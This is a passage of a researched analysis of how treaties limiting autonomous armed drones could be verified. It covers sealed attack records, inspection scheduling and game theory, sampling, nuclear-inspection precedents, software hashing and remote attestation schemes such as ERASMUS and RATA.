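Such a visit would have confirmed only that the tubes held no Tomahawks that day. Still, a Tomahawk is several metres long and has to be delivered to the site. A remotely controlled drone already carries its missiles, so making it autonomous may require no delivery that an inspector could look for.

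### Altmann's impossibility argument

Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone could not attack autonomously. He reasons that only the control software would reveal this capability, and that armed forces would consider inspecting the software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed an inspection, the owner could quickly upload a modified version afterwards.

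This is correct for a single inspection of software, and detargeting is a good example. But other arrangements may still work, because an agreement can change some of the conditions the argument relies on.

New software alone can let a drone's AI fire a missile only if the computer running the AI can send commands to the firing circuit. Suppose that circuit takes commands only from a radio receiver, and the computer has no connection to either. Somebody would then have to open the aircraft and rewire it before the AI could fire. Mittelsteadt's inspection zones depend on this kind of separation. Converting the drone is still possible, but it takes longer and leaves physical traces.

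The argument also assumes that the upload goes unnoticed, which may not be true if the rival monitors the drone's software or its update channel between visits.

The field trials before the upload might be noticed even if the upload itself is missed. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, thought conversion could be as simple as flipping a software switch. But they expected militarily potent autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing under full autonomous control, on a scale that would be hard to hide.

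How much this helps depends on what the agreement allows. A permitted "semi-autonomous" drone may already find, track and prioritise targets, leaving the operator only the final "go", so its trials would test nearly everything a forbidden version needs. Altmann would also exempt close-in defences such as the US Phalanx gun, which have to react faster than people can, and a country could learn a lot about autonomous firing from them.

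Altmann also sets a stricter requirement than the Nitze standard, because he asks for confirmation in advance. His argument therefore rules out agreements that depend only on occasional software inspections, but not those that also slow conversion or monitor for it.

### Sealing a record of each attack

Altmann's own solution is to check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. He and Mark Gubrud proposed this in 2013 for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but still allow remotely operated ones. It would work as follows:

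1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The country keeps the part of this record that covers target selection and the order to attack. A device beside the console stores only a hash of the record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open for anyone to examine.
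3. Another glass box, on the drone, detects the shot and stores the time with a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to this box over the radio link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, download the codes and check that the boxes work. In Altmann's 2024 version they can also download the codes remotely.
5. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the treaty body asks for the original records of some attacks. It picks these at random or because something looked suspicious. It then recomputes each hash and compares it with the one it already holds.

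Suppose the console's glass box shows an order at 14:03:10 and the drone's shows a shot at 14:03:12. The order could have caused the shot. If the shot came at 14:03:08 instead, and the clocks agree, something else must have caused it. The console's code stored on the drone also shows that the two were in contact at about that time. For drones that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann would have the drone first send its data to the control station, which would compute and store both hashes.

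The treaty body would hold only the codes, which reveal nothing about tactics or technology even if someone steals them. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. He sees lack of political will as the main obstacle, and does not know whether states would hand over the original records when asked.

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. A country could film an operator at the controls while software issued the commands, and Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. An operator might also approve whatever the computer suggests without really looking at it. Drones outside the scheme would leave no codes, so the treaty body would need other clues.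 Altmann suggests witnesses, internet searches and signs such as implausibly fast reactions. He also calls for systematic study of ways to cheat.

Timing is a bigger problem for a rival that fears a surprise attack. The first evidence of a violation would be the record of the first forbidden attack, so the scheme cannot meet Nitze's standard for an opening strike. Inspectors also cannot use the records to detect capabilities that a country has but has not used. A drone fleet that has never fought would have no attack records, however autonomous its software. Recording exercises in the same way would give inspectors something to examine in peacetime, though a country could keep the forbidden mode off whenever the recorders were running.

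The scheme would work better against repeated violations in a long war, or when a government cares about its reputation. Commanders who expect to hand over the records of an attack a year later have a reason to keep a person in control. Altmann also thinks states could use sealed records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

### Comparing the options for one drone fleet

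A hypothetical country has 200 large armed drones, each carrying two missiles, and 40 control consoles. It has agreed to have no more than 200 of these drones and to have a person order every attack. The durations below are rough estimates for aircraft of this size.

| What inspectors check | What they can confirm | How long it stays true | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and hard points | The declared fleet can carry 400 missiles at once | Months or longer | Hidden drones, and who or what selects targets |
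| Chips and wiring around weapon release | No onboard AI computer can fire the missiles | Days to weeks | AI on an ordinary processor, or at the control station |
| Installed software | The drone required an operator's order when they looked | Hours | Anything the owner installs afterwards |
| Sealed attack records | A registered console sent an order before the shot | Indefinitely, if the hash stays secure | Unused capabilities, staged records and unregistered drones |

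For small drones, whose payloads crews can swap within hours, the top row would be much less reliable.

Suppose the owner prepares an autonomous version of the software and installs it the night after an inspection. The count of 200 is still correct, but the inspectors' software findings are now wrong. The attack records stay empty until the drones fight. If the onboard computer can trigger the weapon release, the owner has converted the whole fleet overnight.

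If the release circuit responded only to the radio receiver, the same conversion would require rewiring 200 drones. Ten crews, each taking a day per drone, would finish 70 in a week and all 200 in 20 days, so inspectors would have some chance of finding altered drones before the whole fleet was ready. Software at the control station could still send the orders over the radio link in place of a person. Comparing attack records with the number of consoles would help inspectors detect this. If each operator can direct only one attack at a time, operators at 40 consoles could not have directed 120 simultaneous attacks.

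This assurance would make the drone less useful in combat, because a drone that can fire only on a radio command could not fire when an enemy jams the link. Jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy, so a country that expected heavy jamming would probably reject the design.

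## Setting how often to inspect

Once two rivals have chosen what to verify, they have to agree how often to inspect it. Web search engines faced a similar problem in the 1990s. They stored copies of pages that could change at any time, so they had to decide how often to revisit each one. The mathematics that computer scientists developed for this gives a sensible interval between inspections when software updates are routine, but a badly wrong one when a country waits for inspectors to leave before changing anything.

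### Updates that arrive at random

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assumed that a page changes at random at a steady average rate, so that a recent change makes the next one neither more nor less likely. They checked their analysis against data from 270 websites, collected over more than four months. For a weapon, let r be the average number of material changes a day. The chance that a verified snapshot is still true t days after the inspection is

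exp(−rt),

where exp means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If inspectors return every T days, their latest snapshot is true for an average share of the time equal to

(1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT).

If a drone's software undergoes one material change every 30 days on average, the inspectors' record has a 79% chance of still being accurate 7 days after a visit, 37% after 30 days and 5% after 90. With a visit every 30 days, the record would be accurate 63% of the time on average. To keep the chance at 90% or more at all times, inspectors would have to visit about every 3.2 days. A verifier who could accept an average of 90%, with the chance falling to about 81% just before each visit, could wait 6.4 days between visits.

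The table applies the stricter rule, 90% at every moment, to a force with ten bases.

| Average time between material changes | Longest interval between checks | Visits a year for ten bases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5 hours | about 34,600 |
| 7 days | 18 hours | about 4,950 |
| 30 days | 3.2 days | about 1,160 |
| 180 days | 19 days | about 190 |
| 1 year | 38 days | about 95 |

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. That many inspections would keep ten bases at the 90% standard only if the software at each base changed about once every five years.

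Only material changes count towards r, so if one update in ten is material, the interval becomes ten times as long. The two countries may well disagree about which updates are material.

Inspectors could estimate r from their own visits, but counting the differences they find would underestimate it, because a monthly comparison of files shows at most one change a month, however many there were. If 63% of monthly visits find a new file, the underlying rate is about one change a month, not 0.63. A quiet period is also weak evidence of a low rate, because even with an average of one change every 30 days, 5% of 90-day periods would have no changes.

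Cho and Garcia-Molina found that visiting the fastest-changing web pages most often can be the wrong policy, and the same can be true of inspecting weapons. For example, inspectors might have two visits a month to divide between a weapon that changes daily and one that changes monthly. If they divide the visits in proportion to the rates of change, their two records will be right only about 6% of the time on average. One visit to each weapon raises this to 33%, and two visits to the slow one raise it to 39%. A visit to the fast weapon achieves little because the record is usually out of date within a day or two, so a verifier who cares about that weapon needs something other than visits.

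Under the same assumptions, evenly spaced visits work better than purely random ones, which sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. With an average of one change and one visit a month, the record is right 63% of the time if visits are evenly spaced and 50% of the time if they are random.

### A rival who picks the moment

The formula fails against a country that runs forbidden software only between visits. If the visits come every 30 days on known dates, the formula still gives an average of 63%, but the inspectors' record would be wrong nearly all the time. Every inspection would find full compliance, and the inspectors' estimate of r might even fall.

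Unpredictable dates restore some chance of catching the change. If a base receives v visits a year at random moments, and the country keeps the forbidden software there for w days, the chance that a visit falls in that period is

1 − exp(−vw/365).

Eighteen visits a year across ten bases average 1.8 per base. At that rate, inspectors would catch a change that lasts a week at one base about 3.4% of the time. The chance rises to 14% if the change lasts a month and 83% if it lasts a year. Catching the one-week change 90% of the time would take 120 visits a year to each base, or 1,200 in all.

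Even those odds apply only if the country keeps the forbidden software installed for a week. A government planning a surprise attack might install it the night before, and inspectors making 120 random visits a year would have only a 15% chance of visiting during a given 12-hour period. If the government ran field trials first, though, the software would be installed for longer.

Random dates are also useless if the country has time to restore the permitted software before inspectors reach the weapon. Nuclear inspectors call this trick borrowing. A country that has diverted nuclear material from one site fills the gap with material from another during the inspection. Borrowing plutonium means moving a dangerous metal between guarded sites, but restoring a file could take minutes. Crews could do it while inspectors make a three-hour drive from the airport to the base. The notice period therefore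 has to be shorter than the time a crew needs to restore the permitted version, which is hard to arrange when inspectors have to pass through a gate.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this contest since the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a fixed period. The inspector might be choosing which items from an assembly line to check, or which earth tremors to investigate as possible nuclear tests. The other side can count the inspections and decide when to cheat.

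In a small example of the game, the inspector has one visit to use in the next four weeks, and the other country will cheat in at most one week. The inspector loses a point if the country cheats undetected and gains a point for catching it. If the country complies throughout, nobody scores.

Giving each week an equal 25% chance of the visit is a mistake, because the country can wait for the visit and then cheat safely. Three times in four the visit comes before the last week, so the inspector loses 0.75 points on average. Under the formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the best schedule is a 20% chance in each of the first three weeks and 40% in the fourth. The average loss then falls to 0.6 points, because the visit comes in the last week more often, when the country has no time left to cheat afterwards.

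Raising the country's penalty for getting caught from one point to nine also lowers the inspector's average loss, to about 0.23. The best schedule then has about an 8% chance of inspection in each of the first three weeks and a 77% chance in the last. Ikle (1960) pointed out in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a country unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. At a 3.4% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 28 times what a cheat stood to gain.

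The inspector can do better still by publicly committing to a random schedule, announcing the odds but not the dates. In von Stengel's version of the game, the country then complies until the inspector has used the last inspection, and cheats after that. An annual quota has the same weakness, because a country that receives its eighteenth and final visit in October knows it won't be inspected again until the new year. One remedy would be to draw lots every day, with the same small chance of a visit each time, and let the yearly total vary. The host would have to accept that an unlucky year might bring 25 visits.

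These models leave out inspectors' mistakes. *Inspection games in arms control*, a survey by Rudolf Avenhaus and co-authors, recounts that theorists had to bring in statistical decision theory when inspectors began to account for nuclear material, because measurements of material always contain some error. An inspector of drones can miss an altered drone among many unaltered ones, or raise an alarm over a drone that is fine.

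### How many weapons to check

Inspectors can examine a random sample of the weapons at a base instead of all of them. If a country has altered 5% of a large fleet, each randomly chosen weapon has a 95% chance of being unaltered, and the chance that n weapons are all unaltered is 0.95^n. This falls just below 5% at 59 weapons, so checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered weapon.

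Once a fleet is large, its size hardly affects the number of checks needed. Fifty-nine checks are enough for 2,000 drones or 20,000, and 51 would be enough for the 200-drone fleet in the earlier example. The share of altered weapons matters much more. For 95% confidence, finding a change to 1% of a large fleet takes 299 checks, and finding a single altered drone among 200 takes 190. If the country has sent the same forbidden file to every weapon, one check is enough.

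The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has planned such samples using two standard detection probabilities, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). If 5% of a large fleet had been changed, inspectors would need to sample 45 weapons for the high probability of detecting the change and 5 for the low one.

Sampling therefore reduces the work of a visit but doesn't make the visit more likely to come in the right week. If that likelihood is 3.4%, checking 59 weapons gives an overall chance of detection of about 3.2%. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the weapons themselves from a complete list. Dresher warned that a country might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. It could do this by keeping altered drones in an undeclared hangar, for example.

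If inspectors can't visit every base, they have to decide whether to spread their effort or concentrate it. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, by Avenhaus and Kilgour, examines this choice for two parties under inspection. The inspector should divide the effort between them if each extra unit adds less than the one before, but should pick one party at random and concentrate on it if each unit adds more. Sampling fits the first case because the first 59 checks in the example raise the chance of detection from zero to 95%, so the next 59 can add less than five points. A technical examination is closer to the second case if it finds nothing until a full team has opened a drone and traced its wiring.

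### False alarms

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If inspectors or automatic systems check 1,000 weapons every day, and each check wrongly reports a change 0.1% of the time, they will raise about one false alarm a day. If the country cheats once a year and the checks catch it, about 365 of the year's 366 alarms will be false.

The IAEA usually sets the false-alarm probability for its tests of nuclear accounts at 5% or less. It can tolerate such a rate because it draws up these accounts infrequently and has time to investigate a discrepancy. At 5%, daily checks of 1,000 weapons would produce 50 false alarms a day. Limiting them to one a year would require a false-alarm rate of about three in a million per check.

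Repeating a failed check would help if errors were independent, because two failures in a row on the same weapon would then happen by chance only about once in three years across the fleet. But many errors would have a lasting cause, such as a damaged memory chip or an unrecorded legitimate patch, so the weapon would fail the second check too. Waiting for the second check also gives a cheat time to restore the permitted file.

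Checking weekly instead of daily would cut the alarms to about one a week but could delay the discovery of a real change by up to six days. The number of alarms inspectors can investigate properly therefore separately limits how often they can check.

### How nuclear agreements set the interval

The IAEA bases its inspection timetable on how quickly a country could finish cheating, not on how often anything changes. It estimates the conversion time, the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes the country has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made all the other parts. These preparations are equivalent to engineers preparing a software change before an inspection.

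The conversion times below appear in both the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The goals for how quickly to detect a sudden diversion come from the 2001 edition, which allowed more time where the agency had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
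| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For bomb-ready metal, the IAEA's detection goal is three to four times as long as the conversion time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, called this "puzzling". He thought the conversion estimate of 7–10 days was reasonable, since he calculated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A country that began just after an inspection could therefore finish before the IAEA was due to detect it. Cochran added that diplomacy would need far longer than either period, and that the IAEA would not even have time to report to the UN Security Council.

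The agency did not always meet these goals. A 2017 paper from FDD, a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 inspectors fully met the timeliness goals at 85% of facilities holding material that could go directly into a bomb. Cochran blamed limited resources and resistance from member countries for the agency inspecting less often than the goals required.

The IAEA also watches for slow diversion, in which a country removes small amounts of nuclear material that add up to enough for a bomb over an accounting period. Similarly, twelve monthly retrainings might each look immaterial but together turn a navigation model into a targeting model. Inspectors would miss this if they compared each version only with the previous one, so they also need less frequent checks against the original baseline.

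*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that the IAEA draws its overall conclusions about a country roughly once a year. Some countries voluntarily send it extra information every quarter or month, which lets it follow up sooner. A country that wanted to reassure a rival could likewise report its military AI updates more often than an agreement required, though its reports would still need checking.

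New START set a quota of 18 inspections a year instead of a detection time. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, ten covered bases with deployed weapons and eight covered sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. If 5% of a large missile force carried extra warheads all the time, ten random choices a year would have a 40% chance of finding at least one such missile in the first year and 92% within five years.

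Such odds suited a force that changed slowly and was also monitored by satellite. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the verification systems of New START or its predecessors, START I and the INF Treaty. Weaker systems did fail, including the IAEA's earlier inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones.

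New START's eighteen visits a year were a lot by the standards of arms control. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues ranked the treaty second of 31 agreements for the intensity of its verification, just behind START I. Their score covers factors such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether a host can refuse a visit, but not how often visits take place. Still, 1,200 visits a year would be far more than the United States and Russia ever accepted for nuclear weapons.

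The United States and Russia currently accept no nuclear arms inspections from each other. They paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in February 2023 Russia formally suspended them along with exchanges of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year after it expired, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. Nothing has replaced the treaty since it expired in February 2026.

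On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the result "woefully insufficient" and noted that a formal dialogue among the nuclear powers had been under way since 2010 without tangible results.

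In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections a year should verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a technical calculation.

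Some arithmetic supports him. If instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 4% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 10% chance. Both are far from certain, and statistics alone can't show that 10% is enough and 4% is not. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

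### Choosing an interval

A verifier can combine these methods in the following order:

1. Decide which changes would be material. For each one, estimate the average rate of routine changes, r, and the shortest time, E, in which a country could make a prepared change and exploit it.
2. For routine changes, choose the lowest acceptable chance, q, that the snapshot is still true. The interval is −ln(q)/r, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the owner announces its updates, some of these visits can follow the announcements instead.
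3. For deliberate changes, estimate the rival's response time, R, and the time, A, that inspectors need to analyse what they find. A visit has to take place within E − R − A days of the change.
4. If that number is positive and there are enough inspectors, visit every base at least that often. If there are too few, choose visits at random and calculate the chance that one falls within the period. If the number is zero or negative, no interval will work.
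5. Make the notice period shorter than the time needed to restore the permitted version.
6. Choose the sample size, and check that the inspectors can investigate the expected number of alarms.
7. Adopt the shortest interval that any of these steps requires.

The country in the earlier example has 200 large armed drones, now spread evenly over ten bases. Its rival needs seven days to respond to a violation, and the inspectors need one day to analyse their findings. If the drones' wiring separates the onboard computer from the weapon release, ten crews need 20 days to convert the whole fleet. E − R − A is then 12 days, so each base needs about 30 visits a year, or roughly 300 for all ten. The inspectors could publish the dates, because the crews could not convert all 200 drones in the 12 days between visits.

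They could convert 120, however, so the result depends heavily on how many converted drones count as material. The country could convert 60 in six days. If 60 autonomous drones would already be dangerous, the rival would be too late even if it learned of the conversion on the first day, because it needs seven days to respond.

If new software alone can convert the drones, E is a single night, and E − R − A is about minus seven and a half days. Inspecting every hour would not make it positive, because more frequent inspection can lead to earlier detection but can't shorten the response or slow the conversion. Daley makes a similar point about training AI models. If a monitor discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, the discovery is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

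Human inspectors also fall behind routine changes, though less abruptly. According to IAEA recruitment material, the agency's roughly 275 inspectors carried out just over 3,000 inspections and other field visits in 2018, or about 11 each. At that rate, ten bases whose software changed once a year would need about nine inspectors to meet the 90% standard. Monthly changes would require a little over 100 inspectors, and weekly changes about 450, far more than the agency employs for the whole world.

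Inspectors who lived at each base could check far more often, and the INF Treaty set a precedent by stationing inspectors outside missile plants. But few armed forces would want a rival's officers living on their bases, and even resident inspectors could not keep up with software that changed several times a day. If software changes more than a few times a year, the weapons would have to measure and report it automatically, and inspectors would visit mainly to check that the measuring equipment still worked.

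## Checking deployed weapons against a recorded baseline

Automatic checks need a baseline that both governments accept. Inspectors and the host's technicians would first agree on which files on a weapon matter, such as the control software, the model weights and the settings that decide whether an operator has to confirm a target. During an inspection, they would compute a hash of each file. The inspectors could take the hashes home because a hash does not reveal the file. Recomputing the hashes later shows whether the files have changed.

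Mittelsteadt demonstrates this with the Book of Genesis. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the book's 39,808 words into 64 characters, and changing a single comma would produce an entirely different 64. Mittelsteadt thinks that constructing a different program with the same hash might take decades if the hash function is one of the best. Researchers have found flaws in some older functions, however, so a long-lasting agreement would need a procedure for replacing the function it uses.

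The files on a drone need separate hashes because they change at different rates. Crews may load new maps before every mission, so a single hash of all the files would be out of date after the first flight. With separate hashes, inspectors can ignore changes to the maps and still notice new weights.

### Inspectable and sealed zones

Mittelsteadt would narrow the baseline further by dividing the weapon into zones. Inspectors may examine the "verification zones", which contain the functions that an agreement restricts, such as weapon release. The "quarantine zones" stay sealed, and might hold the operating system, fuel management and anything else the owner wants to keep secret. Inspectors assume that every sealed zone contains AI, so they only have to find out whether a command from one can reach the weapon release.

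The owner can prevent this by leaving out the wire between them, or by installing what Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, a small program that every command to the weapon release must pass through. A checkpoint could accept target coordinates from an AI model in a sealed zone but reject an order to fire unless it came from the operator. Mittelsteadt expects such a program, unlike the model, to be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand.

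This arrangement would suit a weapon that changes often. An army could retrain its targeting model every week inside a sealed zone without changing the checkpoint. If the checkpoint and the release software changed only once a year on average, inspectors could meet the earlier 90% standard by checking them every 38 days instead of every 18 hours.

This approach works only for some agreements. Inspectors could confirm that a person has to order each shot, but not how well the drone recognises tanks. An agreement that limited recognition would have to put the weights in an inspectable zone, and every retraining would then change the baseline. The checkpoint also needs its own processor. If it shares one with a sealed operating system, inspectors have to trust that the operating system does not bypass the checkpoint. Mittelsteadt accepts that forcing all commands through one point might slow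 the weapon down, and that opening some zones to inspectors could make the weapon easier to hack.

### Matches and mismatches

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed. If inspectors misunderstood what the targeting model could do when they recorded the baseline, matching hashes will not reveal the mistake. A software hash also may not reflect the crew's settings. The Ukrainian air-defence radar described earlier could have the same hash whether its crew had set it to 5 kilometres or 12.

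A match also does not prove that the software ran properly. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* that an attacker can sometimes exploit a flaw to make a program execute its instructions in the wrong order, or on corrupted data, without altering the program itself. Researchers have built checks that prove a particular function ran, or that log the order in which its instructions ran, but these need more hardware and computing time. They would be worth considering for a rule about operator confirmation, because that rule concerns what happens during a military attack and not just which files are on board.

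A mismatch is even harder to interpret, because inspectors can't judge the size of a change from the hash. The simplest remedy is for the owner to declare the new hash before installing an update, and for inspectors to investigate only undeclared hashes. Mittelsteadt also considers giving inspectors a scrambled but working copy of the code, which would let them compare versions directly. However, he cites a DARPA estimate that someone could undo the best scrambling methods of the time in about a day.

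### Remote attestation step by step

If inspectors have to compute the hashes in person, they can check a weapon only as often as they can visit it. Remote attestation removes this limit. In the usual version, as De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe it, a check has four steps:

1. The monitor sends the device a challenge, typically a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected part of the device measures the software by computing a code from the challenge and the contents of memory. It uses a secret key that the device's other software cannot read.
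3. The device sends the result back.
4. The monitor compares it with the result that the baseline software would have produced.

The challenge stops a device from passing the check by replaying an old answer, and the secret key stops altered software from forging a new one.

Small civilian devices often share their secret key with the monitor because this reduces the computation needed. Rival states should avoid sharing keys, because a government that held the key to its rival's drones could fabricate evidence of a violation, and the rival could dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. Digital signatures avoid both problems because only the weapon holds the signing key. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, say that signatures would work in their attestation design, although each measurement would take more computation.

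Much of this technology is already in commercial use. SUSE, a Linux company, documents how a computer's security chip stores hashes of each stage of start-up and issues a signed list that a third party can verify. *Attestation Security*, part of the manual for the open-source attestation system Keylime, describes checking the start-up log as well as chosen files. If a drone kept a forbidden version in storage, the log would record any start-up from that version. The architecture in Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, does not depend on any particular make of processor, so two countries with different suppliers should find it easier to adopt.

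Researchers have tried attestation on drones too. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), a research programme called HACMS used it in a secure experimental small drone. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a proposed scheme for checking that every drone in a changing swarm has an up-to-date configuration.

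### Swaps between checks

Ordinary remote attestation measures only what is in memory at the moment of the check, so a crew could swap the software between checks. Checking at random times may not help, because the software on the device could detect an incoming request and restore the permitted file before the measurement starts.

ERASMUS, the design by Carpent and colleagues, separates measuring from reporting. The device measures itself on a schedule and stores each result with the time and an authentication code. The monitor collects the results later. Software on the device can delete or damage these records but can't forge them, so a missing record is a reason for suspicion.

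Suppose a drone measures itself every 10 minutes and the monitor collects the results once a day, at midnight. With T_M for the time between measurements and T_C for the time between collections, the monitor should collect

k = T_C / T_M = 1,440 minutes / 10 minutes = 144 records

each time. If collections fall at random points between measurements, the newest record is on average T_M/2, or 5 minutes, old. Each record needs roughly 70 bytes, so a day's worth comes to about 10 kilobytes.

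If a crew installs forbidden weights at 02:03 and restores the permitted ones at 03:03, the six measurements from 02:10 to 03:00 all show the wrong hash, and the monitor finds out at midnight, almost 22 hours after the installation. A single check at midnight would miss the swap. But if the crew restores the permitted weights at 02:07, the measurements at 02:00 and 02:10 both match, and ERASMUS misses the swap too.

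Shortening T_M makes it harder to fit a swap between measurements, and shortening T_C reveals a recorded swap sooner. In this example, a four-minute swap at a random moment has a 40% chance of overlapping a measurement, but a crew that knows the timetable can avoid the measurements entirely. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key. A drone's flight usually lasts much longer than ten minutes, so forbidden software used for a whole flight would probably leave a record if the drone kept measuring itself in the air.

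### Recording the last modification

More frequent measurements can't close the gap completely. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, calculated how much processing time they would take on a very small processor. Measuring 4 kilobytes of memory took 3.6 million cycles. If an intruder could install a program, use it and erase it within a million cycles, the processor would have to spend almost 80% of its time on measurement to guarantee detection.

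Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects any write to program memory. When a write occurs, the circuit records the time where software can read but not alter it, and the next attestation report includes that time. The monitor compares it with the time of the last authorised update. Restoring the permitted file no longer hides a swap, because restoring it is also a write. In the example, the report at midnight would show that the last modification was at 02:07, but not what the crew had installed at 02:03. ERASMUS records the hash of an unauthorised version if it takes a measurement while that version is installed, so a weapon could usefully have both.

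Many small processors lack a trustworthy clock, so De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also designed a version without one. It stores the challenge from the first check after a modification. If the stored challenge is newer than the monitor expects, something has changed since the previous successful check, but the monitor can't tell exactly when.

The extra circuitry came to less than 5% of the test processor. RATA can also save time because, when nothing has changed, the device can report only the protected record. With 8 kilobytes of program memory, this cut the time for a check from about a second to about 50 milliseconds, according to De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues.

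RATA can also help when someone might move forbidden software between devices in a group to evade the checks. Suppose three drones were last modified on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the monitor sends its challenges on Friday and Saturday. If all three pass, they all held permitted software from Wednesday to Friday. The drones don't need synchronised clocks for this.

However, RATA as built protects program memory, not data. An AI model's weights are data, so a weapon's designers would have to store them in the protected program memory. The processors in question have at most about 64 kilobytes of memory, which is far too little for most image-recognition models. RATA also treats every restart as a possible modification, because someone might have rewritten the memory while the device was off. That is sensible for a sensor that runs for years, but a drone is switched off for most of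 its life. Each time a crew switched it on, the monitor would need a fresh measurement of the whole memory, and that measurement would not show what had happened while the drone was off.

### Intervals in use and in proposals

Keylime lets users set the time between integrity checks in seconds, according to its manual. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the default as 2 seconds in *ESAU*, a design for large networks of small devices. They consider this too short for such a network because of communication delays, and set the interval at 30 minutes to an hour. Between these checks, each device would examine itself every 2 to 5 seconds and alert the monitor if something had changed. The researchers note that earlier studies offer no practical standard for choosing the interval.

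An hourly check would be ample for routine updates. Even if a weapon's software changed once a day on average, the record would have about a 96% chance of being right just before the next check.

The calculations need not be a bottleneck either. Hsu and colleagues found that a check took about half a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. In their simulation, 100,000 devices that passed their results up a tree-shaped network finished in 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the tree's shape. A suitable security chip costs between $0.20 and $0.80 in bulk.

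The 2-to-5-second self-check is less reassuring for arms control because it relies on the altered device to report the alteration. Hsu and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter a device's software but not its hardware. They also treat the device's owner as honest and in need of protection from hackers and a prying cloud company. In arms control, the owner is the suspect, and has the access, tools and time to alter the weapon's hardware.

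### Sensors attached to the weapon

Mittelsteadt's version of continuous checking is a device fitted to the weapon that occasionally hashes the weapon's code and broadcasts the hash to an observer. He describes the device as theoretical. It would be practical for a drone parked at a known base, but few commanders would accept a transmitter that gave away a drone's position in flight.

Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that needs no access to the code. Electronic circuits give off faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, as they process instructions. During an inspection, the sensor would learn the drone's normal signal patterns. If it later picked up an unfamiliar one, it would alert inspectors, who could return to find the cause. The sensor responds to what the processor is running, whereas a hash covers only what is in memory. He points to DARPA-funded research in which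 a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99% of the time.

A military base is a difficult place for such a sensor. Mittelsteadt warns that emissions change as circuits age, and that power lines and radar jammers could distort them, so a drone might set off an alarm whenever it moved somewhere new. He also leaves open how well the method would work on machine-learning models. The sensor would probably be better at detecting a new program than a retrained model. A model that keeps the same structure but has new weights goes through much the same sequence of operations, so its emissions may change little.

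### Guarantee processors and their designers' doubts

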